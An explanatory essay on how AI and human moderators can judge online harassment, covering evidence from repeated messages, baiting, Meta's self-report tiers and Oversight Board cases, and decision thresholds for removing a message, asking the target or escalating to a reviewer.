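The framework rates comments by how severe they are, how easily readers can identify the target and how large an audience the sender intended, and how often they recur. "Anti-vaxxers are a huge threat to society", written once, ranks low on all of these. Repeated threats to break the arms of unvaccinated students rank high on severity and frequency, and giving a student's name and dormitory makes a message even more serious. Users who spread misinformation are still protected.

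Foley and Gurakar, who both worked for Patio, tested the framework on 21 volunteers from their own networks. Twelve read the platform's ordinary guidelines and nine read the framework. All of them judged two real conversations. According to Patio's staff, only one contained a violation. In the harmless conversation, the framework group flagged nothing, while the other group flagged an average of 1.7 messages per person, so the framework seems to have prevented false alarms.

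The study also reports that 90% of the framework group removed the one message that broke the rules, compared with 77% of the other group. But its summary statistics imply that three of the nine people in the framework group flagged nothing in that conversation either, so at most six (67%) could have removed the message. By the same reasoning, at most 75% of the other group could have removed it. The framework may therefore just make people flag less, which would also let more abuse through.

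### How much repetition proves

Patio is right to look at repetition, and a calculation shows how powerful that evidence can seem. Suppose that one in every hundred pairs who exchange insults is a harasser and a target, and the other 99 are friends. Suppose also that each message in a series is twice as likely to come from a harasser as from a friend. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each message doubles the first number:

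| Messages seen | Odds of harasser to friend | Chance of harassment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

No single message proves much, but ten together look close to conclusive. A moderator that judged each message separately would estimate a 2% chance of harassment every time and never act.

But the calculation depends on two assumptions that often fail. Friends repeat in-jokes, so a tenth "never come back" may be about as likely to come from a friend as from a harasser. If each message is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a harasser, ten of them raise the chance that the sender is a harasser from 1% to about 2.6%. If friends repeat the line more often than harassers do, each repetition should make the moderator less suspicious.

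The calculation also treats each message as independent evidence. But once a pair has a routine, whether friendly or cruel, the first insult largely predicts the next nine. Suppose the chance of harassment starts at 1%, and a harasser is twice as likely as a non-harasser to send the first message but only 1.1 times as likely to send each of the other nine. The chance then rises to about 4.5%. A moderator that doubled the odds for every message would unjustifiably report 91%.

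The moderator should therefore look for acts that friends rarely repeat, such as following the target between servers or opening a new account after the target blocks the old one. If one such act is 50 times as likely from a harasser, it alone raises the chance of harassment from 1% to about 34%, more than five of the doubling messages would together. The Kotaku in Action users also counted getting around a block as harassment, so people on both sides of a feud might accept that standard.

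Small acts can matter even when none of them breaks a rule. Suppose a player writes a polite "unlucky" every time the same teammate makes a mistake. If the teammate eventually loses their temper, the moderator will see an outburst in reply to one sympathetic word. The moderator should check how often the player writes this to others. If the player writes it to everyone, it is probably a habit, but if only one teammate gets it, that teammate may be right to take it as mockery.

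### Many people sending one message each

Repetition can also come from a crowd. Suppose 300 spectators each send a player one mild criticism, such as "you threw the match". Jhaver and colleagues call this dogpiling, and note that the messages often arrive through private channels, so a sender may not know how many others have written. They argue that it may be unfair to call every sender a harasser, even though harassment has occurred.

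If 300 spectators each send a player one angry message after a match, a moderator that counts messages per sender will miss the pile-on. It has to count the messages that each target receives. But a high count doesn't show that anyone organised the pile-on, since the spectators can get angry independently. The platform could protect the player by holding back messages from strangers for a day, without punishing any of the spectators.

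Organised attacks deserve a different response. *The Chilling* (2025), which examines attacks on journalists, observes that much moderation research focuses on how to handle a single toxic post, and calls for tools for dealing with coordinated groups. It suggests warning the group's members first, then disrupting their coordination if they continue. Warning first seems sensible, because it gives someone who didn't realise how many others had written a chance to stop.

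### Baiting a rival into a punishment

One of the Kotaku in Action users complained that some people provoke angry replies and then present them as evidence of harassment. The tactic is possible, though it is also a convenient thing for someone accused of harassment to believe. Suppose the target in the quarrel mocked the stammer because they knew the sender would reply rudely, and then reported the reply. The moderator would see an insult, a laugh and a complaint from the person insulted.

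Facebook's rule would have rewarded baiting, though nothing suggests that the Critic in the "cowardly bot" case was doing this. Someone could insult a rival's whole group, wait for a personal insult in return, and report it. Requiring moderators to read the conversation first would make this harder.

Baiters can also tamper with the conversation. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that Discord users can edit or delete their messages without leaving an accessible history, and can forge a conversation by copying someone's name and avatar. A baiter could therefore delete the provocation before reporting the reply. If the platform keeps deleted messages for a short time, its moderator should check them before acting on the report.

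Outsiders can provoke both sides of a feud at once. Kotaku in Action users described trolls who harassed both GamerGate's supporters and its opponents and blamed each group for the attacks on the other. A moderator that asked which group started the fight could then get a sincere, well-documented answer from each side, and both answers would be wrong.

Someone who files many reports may be baiting others, or may be the target of harassment by many people. Even if the people they report were usually replying to them, that doesn't prove baiting, because a target of harassment may also answer back before reporting. A moderator should therefore treat a high number of reports as a reason to read the earlier messages, and never as a reason to ignore the next complaint.

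## The target's complaint, consent and silence

A complaint from the target can partly make up for history that the moderator hasn't seen. If the player who received "you're useless, never come back" reports it, the friendly reading becomes much less likely, even though the moderator has learned nothing about the past ten years. A platform could go further and let the target decide. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

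1. The target knows the history between the two people.
2. Whether conduct is unwanted depends partly on the target.
3. So when the record leaves a case in doubt, the target's word should settle it.

The target usually knows more about the history than any outsider. They heard the voice call and remember how the joke began. But the platform may know things the target doesn't, such as whether a stranger is using the same device as someone the target blocked last month. Kim and Palomares's experiment suggested that even a close friend can misjudge what the sender meant.

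The second premise is that consent can change what an act is. Taking a friend's bicycle is borrowing if the friend has given permission and theft otherwise. Platforms accept a version of this premise. In *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, Davis explained in 2021 that what is "unwanted" can be subjective, so Meta would rely on context from the recipient before removing sexualised comments.

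A message isn't harassment just because its target dislikes it. Politicians don't want criticism, and the Critic in the "cowardly bot" case didn't want an answer. In a private chat, the target's objection is nearly enough to show that the messages should stop, because nobody is entitled to an unwilling listener. In a public argument it counts for less, because other people have an interest in hearing both sides.

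Even if both premises were completely true, the conclusion would need more support. Targets don't always say what they think, and many say nothing. "Settle" is also ambiguous, since a platform could require a complaint before it acts or treat a complaint as sufficient reason to act. Meta requires a complaint before acting on some kinds of conduct, but doesn't treat one as sufficient for every kind.

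### Meta's four tiers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the policy that covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, sorts conduct into four tiers. The first protects everyone, including celebrities, from the most severe acts, such as calls for their suicide. The second adds protections for private people and those with limited fame. Neither tier normally requires the target to complain, but Meta needs some evidence that contact is unwanted before treating it as harassment.

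Tier 3 covers milder attacks, such as swearing at someone or making negative claims about their character. Private adults have to report these attacks themselves to be protected, while private minors get the same protection without reporting. But Tier 3 also lists items that Meta removes only if the target reports them, even when the target is a minor. Tier 4 protects only private minors.

| Conduct | Tier | Private adult | Private minor |
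|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for someone's suicide, or calling them a "slut" | 1 | No complaint needed | No complaint needed |
| Ranking people by their looks | 2 | No complaint needed | No complaint needed |
| Swearing at someone, or attacking their character or ability | 3 | Target must report | No complaint needed |
| Unwanted edited pictures, or neutral or positive remarks about someone's body | 3 | Target must report | Target must report |
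| Accusing someone of a crime | 4 | Not protected | No complaint needed |

Whether Meta waits for the target to complain depends largely on how severe the conduct is. Waiting is dangerous when someone calls for a person's suicide, because the call can do great harm if it isn't a joke. Friends often swear at each other, so waiting for a complaint about swearing prevents many false alarms. A remark like "nice legs" contains nothing offensive, and the recipient's objection may be all that distinguishes it from a welcome compliment, which would explain why even a minor has to report it.

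The target's age changes the answer mainly for the milder attacks in the middle of the table. Meta's reason is that bullying can have a greater emotional impact on minors, so missing it can do more harm.

Under these rules, "useless" is probably a negative claim about ability, and "never come back" may be a call for exclusion. If the players are adults, the message stays up until the target reports it. The friend will never report it, but the persecuted player might, and if so the rule separates the two cases without the moderator knowing anything about the past. If the players are fifteen, the message comes down in both cases, which protects the persecuted teenager but also interrupts a harmless joke between the two friends.

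Meta makes a similar trade-off for adults in Tier 1. Davis and Bhattacharyya acknowledged in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) that "hi slut" might not be bullying between two close friends. Meta removes the word regardless of intent because it wants a baseline of safety for everyone. The article also reported that bullying and harassment accounted for 14 to 15 of every 10,000 content views on Facebook, but this figure excluded content that Meta could judge only with further information, such as a report from the target.

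In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case notice updated in June 2025, Meta defends the self-report rule by saying that it leaves room for "banter among friends" and neutral commentary. The study of Instagram conversations by Park and colleagues offers some independent support. Outsiders in that study often flagged jokes between friends, so a platform that acted on every bystander's report could interrupt a lot of banter.

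A complaint still has to concern something on the list. In 2026 someone posted an altered video of a health campaigner, in which she appeared to take an official job and give advice she had never given. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company left the video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery didn't cover fabricating a person's conduct. On that reading, the rule would not have covered the video even if the campaigner had reported it. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision in September.

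### Nine reports and none from the target

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) describes a Facebook post that nine people reported, though its target did not. The post shared a video in which a woman filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the caption called the target a "male student who thinks he's a girl". It drew about 43,000 views.

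Meta told the Board that the post would have broken its rule on claims about gender identity if she had reported it. But it said its specialists would still have kept the post up for its news value, so her complaint might not have changed the result.

The Board agreed by consensus that, without her report, the post didn't break the bullying rules. A majority also defended self-reporting as an appropriate way to check that a target feels attacked before Meta acts. But the Board was concerned about the burden self-reporting puts on targets, and warned that it could grow because Meta announced in January 2025 that it would reduce automated detection of less severe violations.

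The Board also found that when several people report the same post, Meta's system merges their reports, and the target's may be lost among them. If the woman in the bathroom had been the tenth person to report the video, a reviewer might have seen only a bystander's report and closed the case. Meta replied that human reviewers check such content several times before the system starts closing reports automatically, which makes it more likely that one of them will notice the target's own report. The Board asked Meta to choose the report most likely to come from the target, and Meta said in its update for the second half of 2025 that this work was partly under way.

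A platform that requires reports to come from the target should at least make sure it can identify those reports. Software can check whether the reporter is the target much more easily than it can judge a friendship.

The Board also asked Meta to let users name connected accounts, such as a friend's, that could report on their behalf. Meta said this was technically difficult and open to abuse. According to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), it was still assessing the idea in September 2026, and the main challenge was verifying that the person reporting was authorised.

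That is a serious objection to acting on the word of anyone who claims to be a friend. It is weaker against friends whom the target has named in their account settings, because the target authorised them by naming them. A controlling partner could pressure the target into naming them, and a protective friend might report jokes that the target enjoys. Meta could reduce both risks by telling the target about each report and letting them remove a friend at any time.

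### Messages that the target never sees

Targets can't report messages they don't know about. In the persecution, the sender tells other players to shun the target, and those messages go to everyone except the target. They may do more damage than the insults.

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns a woman who had already closed her account. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted a video of a woman in a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. Two people reported it. One appealed and later told the Board that the video was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend who hadn't consented. No one at Meta reviewed the post until the Board raised it.

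Meta then decided that the video could stay up for adults. It said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she hadn't reported the video. It added that a report from her would have made the post a violation. The Board overturned the decision in June 2026. The rule concerned intimate images, but the same mistake could happen under any rule that relies on self-reports. A missing complaint is evidence of contentment only if the target has seen the message and has a way to complain.

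Connected accounts wouldn't have helped this woman unless she had named one before leaving. Some Board members suggested letting other users report on behalf of recognisable people who have no account. Meta's worry about false claims applies more strongly here, but such a report could trigger a review without automatically removing anything.

### Why people don't report

Many targets see the message and still say nothing. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, published a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in 2025. According to its *New report reveals 7 in 10 children experience harm online*, 71% said they had experienced harm online, but only 36% of those children had reported it to the platform.

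"Harm" in this survey included misinformation, which only 23% of the affected children reported, so the rate for harassment may well be higher than 36%. The children's reasons for not reporting would apply to harassment too: too many steps (35%), confusing categories (31%) and, for some, worries about anonymity, particularly when they knew the other person offline. Four in ten agreed that platforms don't respond or take too long. Among the children who had reported something, 83% found the process easy, but that figure leaves out those who gave up before finishing.

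Vulnerable children were more likely to report than other children (54% versus 33%), according to Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how kids report online harm*, a summary of the same survey. A moderator therefore shouldn't assume that the people at greatest risk are always the least likely to report.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found an even lower figure in its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). According to the data reproduced in Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 response to exposure to harmful content*, 12% of children reported harmful content after seeing it and 11% used blocking. Seeing harmful content is different from being its target, which may explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

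Some of this silence may be a reasonable response to experience. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds* shows, from the same Ofcom data, that the share of reports that platforms said they would look into rose from 13% to 27% after new safety duties took effect. The share that led to content being deactivated fell from 41% to 27%. The fall might mean that children were reporting milder material, but a child whose report achieves nothing has less reason to file another.

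Adults give similar reasons. Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) reports a survey of 10,000 American women, run with the National Organization for Women, in which 27% had experienced online abuse. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade news site, reports that some respondents thought reporting wouldn't help, while others found it too slow or emotionally draining. More than 40% of the women who had experienced abuse said that at least one incident involved someone they knew personally. Incogni sells privacy services and so has an interest in alarming results, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this last figure.

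Abuse by acquaintances is especially hard to moderate under a self-report rule. A stranger may never find out who reported them, but in a chat between two people the sender knows at once. The target may then have to face the sender at school or work the next morning. The target's silence is therefore least informative when the two people share a lot of offline history, which is also when the moderator most needs the target's help.

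A moderator can't treat silence as a sign of distress, because friends who are happy with an exchange don't report it either. But it can look for objections outside the report form. Meta told the Board that when it judges whether sexually harassing contact is unwanted, it considers whether the recipient expressed discomfort, asked the sender to stop, blocked them or reported the contact. An AI moderator could use the same signals for ordinary insults, for example by counting "Can you not" in the chat as an objection even if the target never files a report.

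### Complaints used as weapons

A target can also complain dishonestly. Someone might bait a rival into an insult and then report it, as the last section described. A former friend might report years of jokes they enjoyed at the time. Meta mentions the risk of abuse and false claims in its replies to the Board, but gives no figures for how often either happens.

Requiring a self-report gives some protection against organised campaigns of false reports. A crowd that wants to silence someone can file a thousand reports, but Meta's rule disregards them unless one comes from the target of the reported behaviour. The same rule also means ignoring the nine bystanders in the bathroom case.

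The moderator should treat a complaint as good evidence that the target doesn't want more messages like the one reported, but as much weaker evidence that the sender did something wrong. Even a malicious complainer may be telling the truth about not wanting more messages. The platform can stop the sender from messaging the target on the strength of the complaint alone, because if the complaint is false, the sender loses contact with only one person, who didn't want to hear from them. Before it suspends the sender's account, the platform should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the complainer's word.

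### What consent covers

A target who welcomes one joke hasn't agreed to every joke that follows. Consent can be limited by subject, audience and time. Friends may insult each other's aim every night and still agree that a parent's illness is off limits. A player may enjoy being called "useless" by one old friend but hate hearing it from five new teammates who have picked it up. People can also grow tired of a joke they once enjoyed.

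The moderator shouldn't hold past laughter against a complaint. If the hurt friend reports the nightly insults, a year of "lol" doesn't show the report is false. The moderator should stop the insults without punishing friends who had little reason to think they were doing harm.

The complaint also changes how the moderator should judge later messages. Once the friends know that the target objects, they can no longer say they thought everyone was enjoying it. But if the platform keeps the complaint confidential, they may not know, and their next insult may be as innocent as the last. Telling the friends gives them fair warning but may expose the target to retaliation, so the target should have a say in whether the platform tells them.

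A complaint has limits too, since someone who reports a joke about their weight may be happy with the jokes about their driving. A moderator that responds by blocking all contact between the friends may do more damage than the joke did.

Two friends who agree to call each other a slur also can't consent on behalf of everyone else in the channel. The captain's next recruit may watch the current newcomer laugh off the insults and decide not to join. These are reasons to moderate public messages, but the complaint is then about their effect on the channel, not about harassment of the target. Asking the friends to move the joke to a private chat would usually be enough.

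Protecting onlookers explains only part of Meta's approach, because the company also enforces its tiers in messages, where removing "hi slut" from a chat between two consenting friends protects neither of them. The better defence is that Meta often can't tell whether the recipient consents, and has decided that missing an unwelcome insult of this kind is worse than removing a friendly one.

### The value of a complaint, an "it's fine" and silence

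A made-up example shows why a complaint is much better evidence than silence. Suppose targets receive 1,000 insults, 100 of them unwelcome and 900 welcome. Before the moderator hears anything, each insult has a 10% chance of being unwelcome. The table shows how that chance changes under different reporting rates. The 36% and 12% reporting rates come from the two surveys of children and are only rough stand-ins for harassment. The rates for welcome insults are guesses.

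| Unwelcome insults that targets report | Welcome insults that targets report | Chance of unwelcome after a complaint | Chance of unwelcome after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1% | 80% | 6.7% |
| 12% | 1% | 57% | 9.0% |
| 36% | 10% | 29% | 7.3% |

In the first row, targets report 36 unwelcome insults and 9 welcome ones, so 80% of complaints are about unwelcome insults. The other 64 unwelcome insults and 891 welcome ones go unreported, so silence lowers the chance that an insult was unwelcome only from 10% to 6.7%. A complaint is much weaker evidence if people often report messages they didn't mind, as in the last row. Silence is weak evidence in every row because most targets of unwelcome insults don't report them.

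An explicit "it's fine" is stronger evidence of consent than silence if the target can answer freely. Suppose the moderator asks all 1,000 targets in private, and 80% of those who welcomed the insult say it's fine, as do 30% of those who didn't. Among targets who say it's fine, the chance that the insult was unwelcome falls from 10% to 4%. If the sender can read the replies and that 30% rises to 60%, the chance falls only to 7.7%. Even a sincere answer covers only the jokes so far, and a later complaint should override it.

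Silence can be stronger evidence when the target has reported people before. Suppose a player reported two strangers last month and has clearly read a friend's insults but hasn't reported them. The player knows how to complain and has been willing to do it, so the moderator can reasonably give this silence some weight, unless the player would find it harder to report this friend than a stranger.

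## Choosing whether to act, ask or abstain

A complaint, a reply or silence changes the probability that an insult is harassment. A moderator that thinks an insult is 10% likely to be harassment could still remove the message, leave it up or ask the target about it. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a message is harassment, given the visible record. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss carries a loss of 4. These numbers, like the other losses in the worked examples below, are illustrative. The 4-to-1 ratio means the platform would rather remove three friendly insults than leave up one piece of harassment.

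If the moderator removes the message, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it leaves the message up, the expected cost is 4p. Removing the message is cheaper when:

1 − p < 4p, so p > 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2

More generally, if a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the moderator should act when p is above F/(F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the moderator should remove some messages that are probably harmless. At p = 0.3, for example, it removes the message even though there is a 70% chance that the two people are joking. This is hard on friends whose jokes are removed.

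Ten of the hundred identical exchanges are part of a persecution, so p is 0.1. Removing them all does 90 units of harm and leaving them all up does 40, so the moderator should leave them up unless it can get more information.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that asking the target carries a loss of 0.2, for the interruption and delay, and that the answer always reveals the truth. The moderator then makes no mistakes after asking, so the total loss is 0.2 for any p.

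- Asking beats leaving the message up when 0.2 < 4p, so p > 0.05.
- Asking beats removing it when 0.2 < 1 − p, so p < 0.80.

Asking is therefore best for any p between 0.05 and 0.80. For the hundred exchanges, it halves the cost from 40 units to 20.

But some targets will hide the truth. Suppose 30% of harassed targets say "it's fine", perhaps because they are afraid of the sender, while teased friends always answer truthfully. If the moderator follows the answers, it never removes a friendly insult, but it leaves up 30% of the harassment. The expected loss from asking is now 0.2 + 0.3 × 4p, or 0.2 + 1.2p.

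- Asking beats leaving the message up when 0.2 + 1.2p < 4p, so p > 0.2/2.8, or about 0.07.
- Asking beats removing it when 0.2 + 1.2p < 1 − p, so p < 0.8/2.2, or about 0.36.

The table shows the expected cost of each choice at five values of p.

| p | Leave up | Remove | Ask, all answers true | Ask, 30% of harassed targets say "it's fine" | Best choice with unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
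| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Leave up |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | Ask |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Remove |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.28 | Remove |

When targets' answers are unreliable, asking is the best choice over a narrower range of p, mostly because the upper limit falls. When p is low, few targets are being harassed, so few can give a false "it's fine". When p is 0.5, false reassurance leads the moderator to leave up harassment in 15% of all cases, with a loss of 4 each time. If a message already looks bad, a frightened target who is asked about it may talk the moderator out of correctly removing it.

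Above about p = 0.45, the target's reassurance shouldn't change the moderator's decision. At p = 0.5, for example, an "it's fine" lowers the chance of harassment only to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.50), or 23%, which is still above the 20% threshold for removing the message. The moderator would remove it whatever the target said, so it should not ask the target first.

The range shrinks quickly as false reassurance becomes more common:

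| Harassed targets who say "it's fine" | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 and 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.07 and 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.13 and 0.24 |
| 75% or more | Never |

If false reassurance rises from 30% to 60% because the sender can read the replies, the range in which asking makes sense shrinks by more than half.

Friends may also answer falsely. If 10% of teased friends object out of spite and 30% of harassed targets say "it's fine", asking is best only when the probability of harassment is between about 0.10 and 0.33.

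### Where the rule comes from

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. In the simplest version, which Chow analysed further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of t. The machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 − t.

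If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, a machine choosing between two characters should reject when the probability of either one is between 0.2 and 0.8. The harassment example has the same upper limit, but its lower limit is 0.05 because the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm.

Chow's rule assigns a loss to not deciding. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) adds a way to calculate the value of an answer, which is the expected loss of deciding without it minus the expected loss of deciding with it. An answer that couldn't change the decision is therefore worth nothing. At p = 0.2, removing the message and leaving it up both have an expected loss of 0.8, so a truthful answer would save 0.8. No answer can be worth more than that with these losses, so a moderator should never ask a question if asking adds a loss greater than 0.8. At p = 0.9, a truthful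 answer is worth only 0.1.

A rejected case usually goes to a person, who can also be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018), an early paper on learning to defer, describes how to train a model to defer based on both its own likely accuracy on each case and the person's. A model that defers based only on its own uncertainty may pass on cases that the person can't judge either.

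### When a human reviewer can help

Suppose a review costs 0.3 and the reviewer sees only the same two lines of text as the model. If the model's estimate of 0.1 is accurate, the reviewer's best choice is still to leave the message up, at an expected cost of 0.4. The review therefore raises the total expected cost from 0.4 to 0.7. The reviewer might even do worse by feeling sure of an interpretation that the record doesn't support.

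A person helps when they know or can find out something the model can't. A volunteer who has played with both people for years may know at once what "never come back" means. A reviewer may have permission to open logs that the platform keeps from the model. Even a reviewer without extra knowledge or access can help if the model has misread the words, because correcting that mistake doesn't require the missing history.

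People should also settle questions about standards, such as whether the captain's newcomers must put up with insults.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to separate such conflicts over values from other kinds of disagreement. They ran five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano and told each to focus on a different one of harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. The researchers then measured how similar the explanations were.

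If the copies give similar explanations but reach different decisions, they may understand the comment the same way but disagree about what matters. Wawer and Chudziak suggest sending these comments to people. If the explanations also differ, the copies may be interpreting the comment differently, possibly because they lack context.

The researchers tested whether this method could identify the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most, using 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset that preserves each annotator's rating. Given one of these disputed comments and one from the rest, the method ranked the disputed comment higher about 72% of the time. The figure was 61% using a single model's stated confidence and 66% using only the split in the five votes.

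This is a modest improvement, and annotators can disagree for reasons other than values. The five copies also share the same training and receive the same record. They might all label "you're useless, never come back" as abusive because the record doesn't show the ten years of friendship. A platform should not treat their agreement as a sign that no context is missing.

### Learning when to escalate

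*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned method for deciding whether to trust a model or call a person. The model could answer that the content broke the rule, that it didn't, that the evidence was inconclusive, or that the rule's definition was inconclusive. A second, much simpler model then estimated the chance that the answer was correct, using the probabilities the first model gave to the possible answers, the confidence it stated, and whether it had chosen one of the inconclusive options. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system sent the case to a reviewer.

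In one test on English texts about hate, self-harm, sex and violence, GPT-4o-mini answered about 900 items and got 150 wrong. The second model escalated 148 answers, while the cheapest simple measure of uncertainty escalated 331. The researchers put the total cost at $38 with the second model, $132 with the simple measure and $127 if every answer was trusted.

These savings are overstated. The paper's cost formula leaves out the cost of an error once a reviewer catches it, and then subtracts that cost again. To count each error once, we can work backwards from the paper's accuracy scores, which imply that 105 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong and that another 45 wrong answers got through. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. Measured in errors, the costs are:

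- Trusting every answer: 150
- Using the second model: 45 + 148 × 0.64 = about 140

The saving is about 7%. The second model still costs much less than the simple measure (about 245 on the same basis), but mostly because it avoids reviews that weren't worth paying for.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of an error. Bachar and colleagues based their estimate on the business a company loses when customers leave, and that loss is probably much smaller than the harm to a persecuted player. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same 148 escalations would cut the total cost by about 60%. The researchers acknowledge that real costs vary with severity and that their model holds them fixed.

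The results were also mixed on short videos in 12 languages. Even by the paper's own formula, using the second model was worse than trusting every answer for two of the nine language models tested. All nine were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Neither dataset focused on people with a shared past. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error sent to them, which is unrealistic when they see the same two lines as the model.

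The two inconclusive options are more useful for insults between people who know each other. The proposed system sends a case to a senior reviewer when evidence is missing, while an unclear definition prompts the company to update its rules or retrain the model. However, a senior reviewer won't know about a ten-year friendship either, so when evidence is inconclusive, the system should first search for the missing facts or ask about them, if either could find them.

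### Acting first when delay is dangerous

So far, the downside of asking a question has been the same for every message. But a threatening message can do harm while the moderator waits for an answer, so the moderator also has to decide whether to hide it in the meantime.

Let h be the cost of temporarily hiding a harmless message, and d the harm that a harmful message does if it stays up during the wait. Hiding it first is better when:

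h(1 − p) < dp, so p > h/(h + d)

For an ordinary insult between adults, h and d might both be 0.1. The moderator should then hide the message during the wait only if it is more than 50% likely to be harassment. For a threat to attack someone tonight, h might still be 0.1 but d might be 10. The threshold falls to 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, so the moderator should hide a message that has a 2% chance of being a real threat, and ask afterwards.

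If a player writes that they are waiting outside the target's house, the moderator should immediately alert someone who can help, because hiding the message may not be enough. The moderator may be able to ask the target at the same time whether the message is a joke, but it shouldn't wait for the reply before sending the alert.

Danger to children also justifies acting before asking. A child may not recognise that an adult's friendly messages are an attempt to exploit them, so the child saying "it's fine" is weak evidence. A question could also alert the adult, if the adult has access to the child's account. The moderator should stop the contact and pass the case to trained staff before asking the child anything.

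*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a suitable arrangement for urgent cases, in which a language model moves severe threats to the front of the review queue or bypasses the reviewer. Meta uses similar reasoning in its tiers and removes the most severe attacks without waiting for the target to complain.

A threshold of 1% will produce many false alarms. Among messages that are exactly 1% likely to be real threats, the moderator would hide 99 harmless ones for every real one. This is tolerable if the moderator restores the harmless messages within minutes, but banning their senders would be unreasonable. Even with this low threshold, the moderator shouldn't hide every violent phrase, because a mock death threat about unwashed dishes may be far less than 1% likely to be real.

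### Actions that are hard to undo

A moderator that hides a friendly insult by mistake can restore the message and apologise. Lifting a mistaken ban undoes less of the harm, because the player may already have missed a tournament or lost their place on the team. A public rebuke can be worse, because everyone in the channel sees the accusation of harassment and some may never see the correction.

The moderator should therefore require stronger evidence for a ban than for hiding a message. If a mistaken ban does 20 units of harm and a miss still does 4, a ban is better than doing nothing only when p is above 20/24, or about 0.83.

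However, if a milder step is available, a ban should be compared with that step rather than with doing nothing. Suppose that hiding the message does 1 unit of harm when it is a mistake, and prevents 3 of the 4 units of harm when it isn't. A ban would then prevent only 1 more unit of harm than hiding the message, while a mistaken ban would do 19 more units of harm than mistakenly hiding it. The ban is better only when p is above 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95, so a platform that compared bans only with doing nothing would ban too many people.

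A ban can still be justified at a lower probability if it prevents much more harm. The persecutor may return every night or move on to other targets, and hiding one message won't stop that. The moderator should count this future harm when choosing the penalty and look for further evidence before imposing it.

Hiding a message is reversible only if someone or something restores it. A joke about a match is no longer funny if it reappears three days later, and a message that waits indefinitely in a review queue is effectively deleted. The platform should set a deadline after which the message returns automatically, unless the moderator has found a reason to keep it hidden.

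Leaving a message up isn't fully reversible either. The platform can delete an insult later, but the target may already have read it, so doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish general descriptions of how their models should behave, which may affect how those models moderate. OpenAI updated its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

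The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on using context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report that quotes from it, models shouldn't use earlier information just because they have it. They should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or meant for a different audience. They should also distinguish what a user said from what they themselves inferred.

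This is good guidance for a moderator that can read ten years of messages. The friendship may have ended last month, and the moderator is only inferring that the two people enjoy insulting each other, which neither may ever have confirmed.

OpenAI's Model Spec asks the model to state its assumption or ask, rather than silently decide, when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action could have serious consequences. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. A moderator could similarly leave a long-running joke alone until the target's replies change or the sender brings up a new subject.

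Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also reads the Model Spec as telling models to seek clarification when they need it or offer a safer alternative. But he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bank example is open to that criticism, because asking a question does little harm compared with sending money to a fraudster, and the user has no reason to lie, whereas someone being harassed may have a strong one.

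The guidance also focuses on the user's intentions. An earlier version of the Spec, from OpenAI (2025), told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In moderation, the platform gives the instructions, while the players may never have spoken to the model. A model could therefore ask the platform what "harassment" means without asking the target what the insult meant. The platform should tell the model when it may contact players, and give it a private way to do so.

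KIberblick also reports that preferences inferred from context can't override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a platform tells the model to remove every insult, the model probably shouldn't make an exception for two players who seem to enjoy trading them unless the platform has written that exception into its rules.

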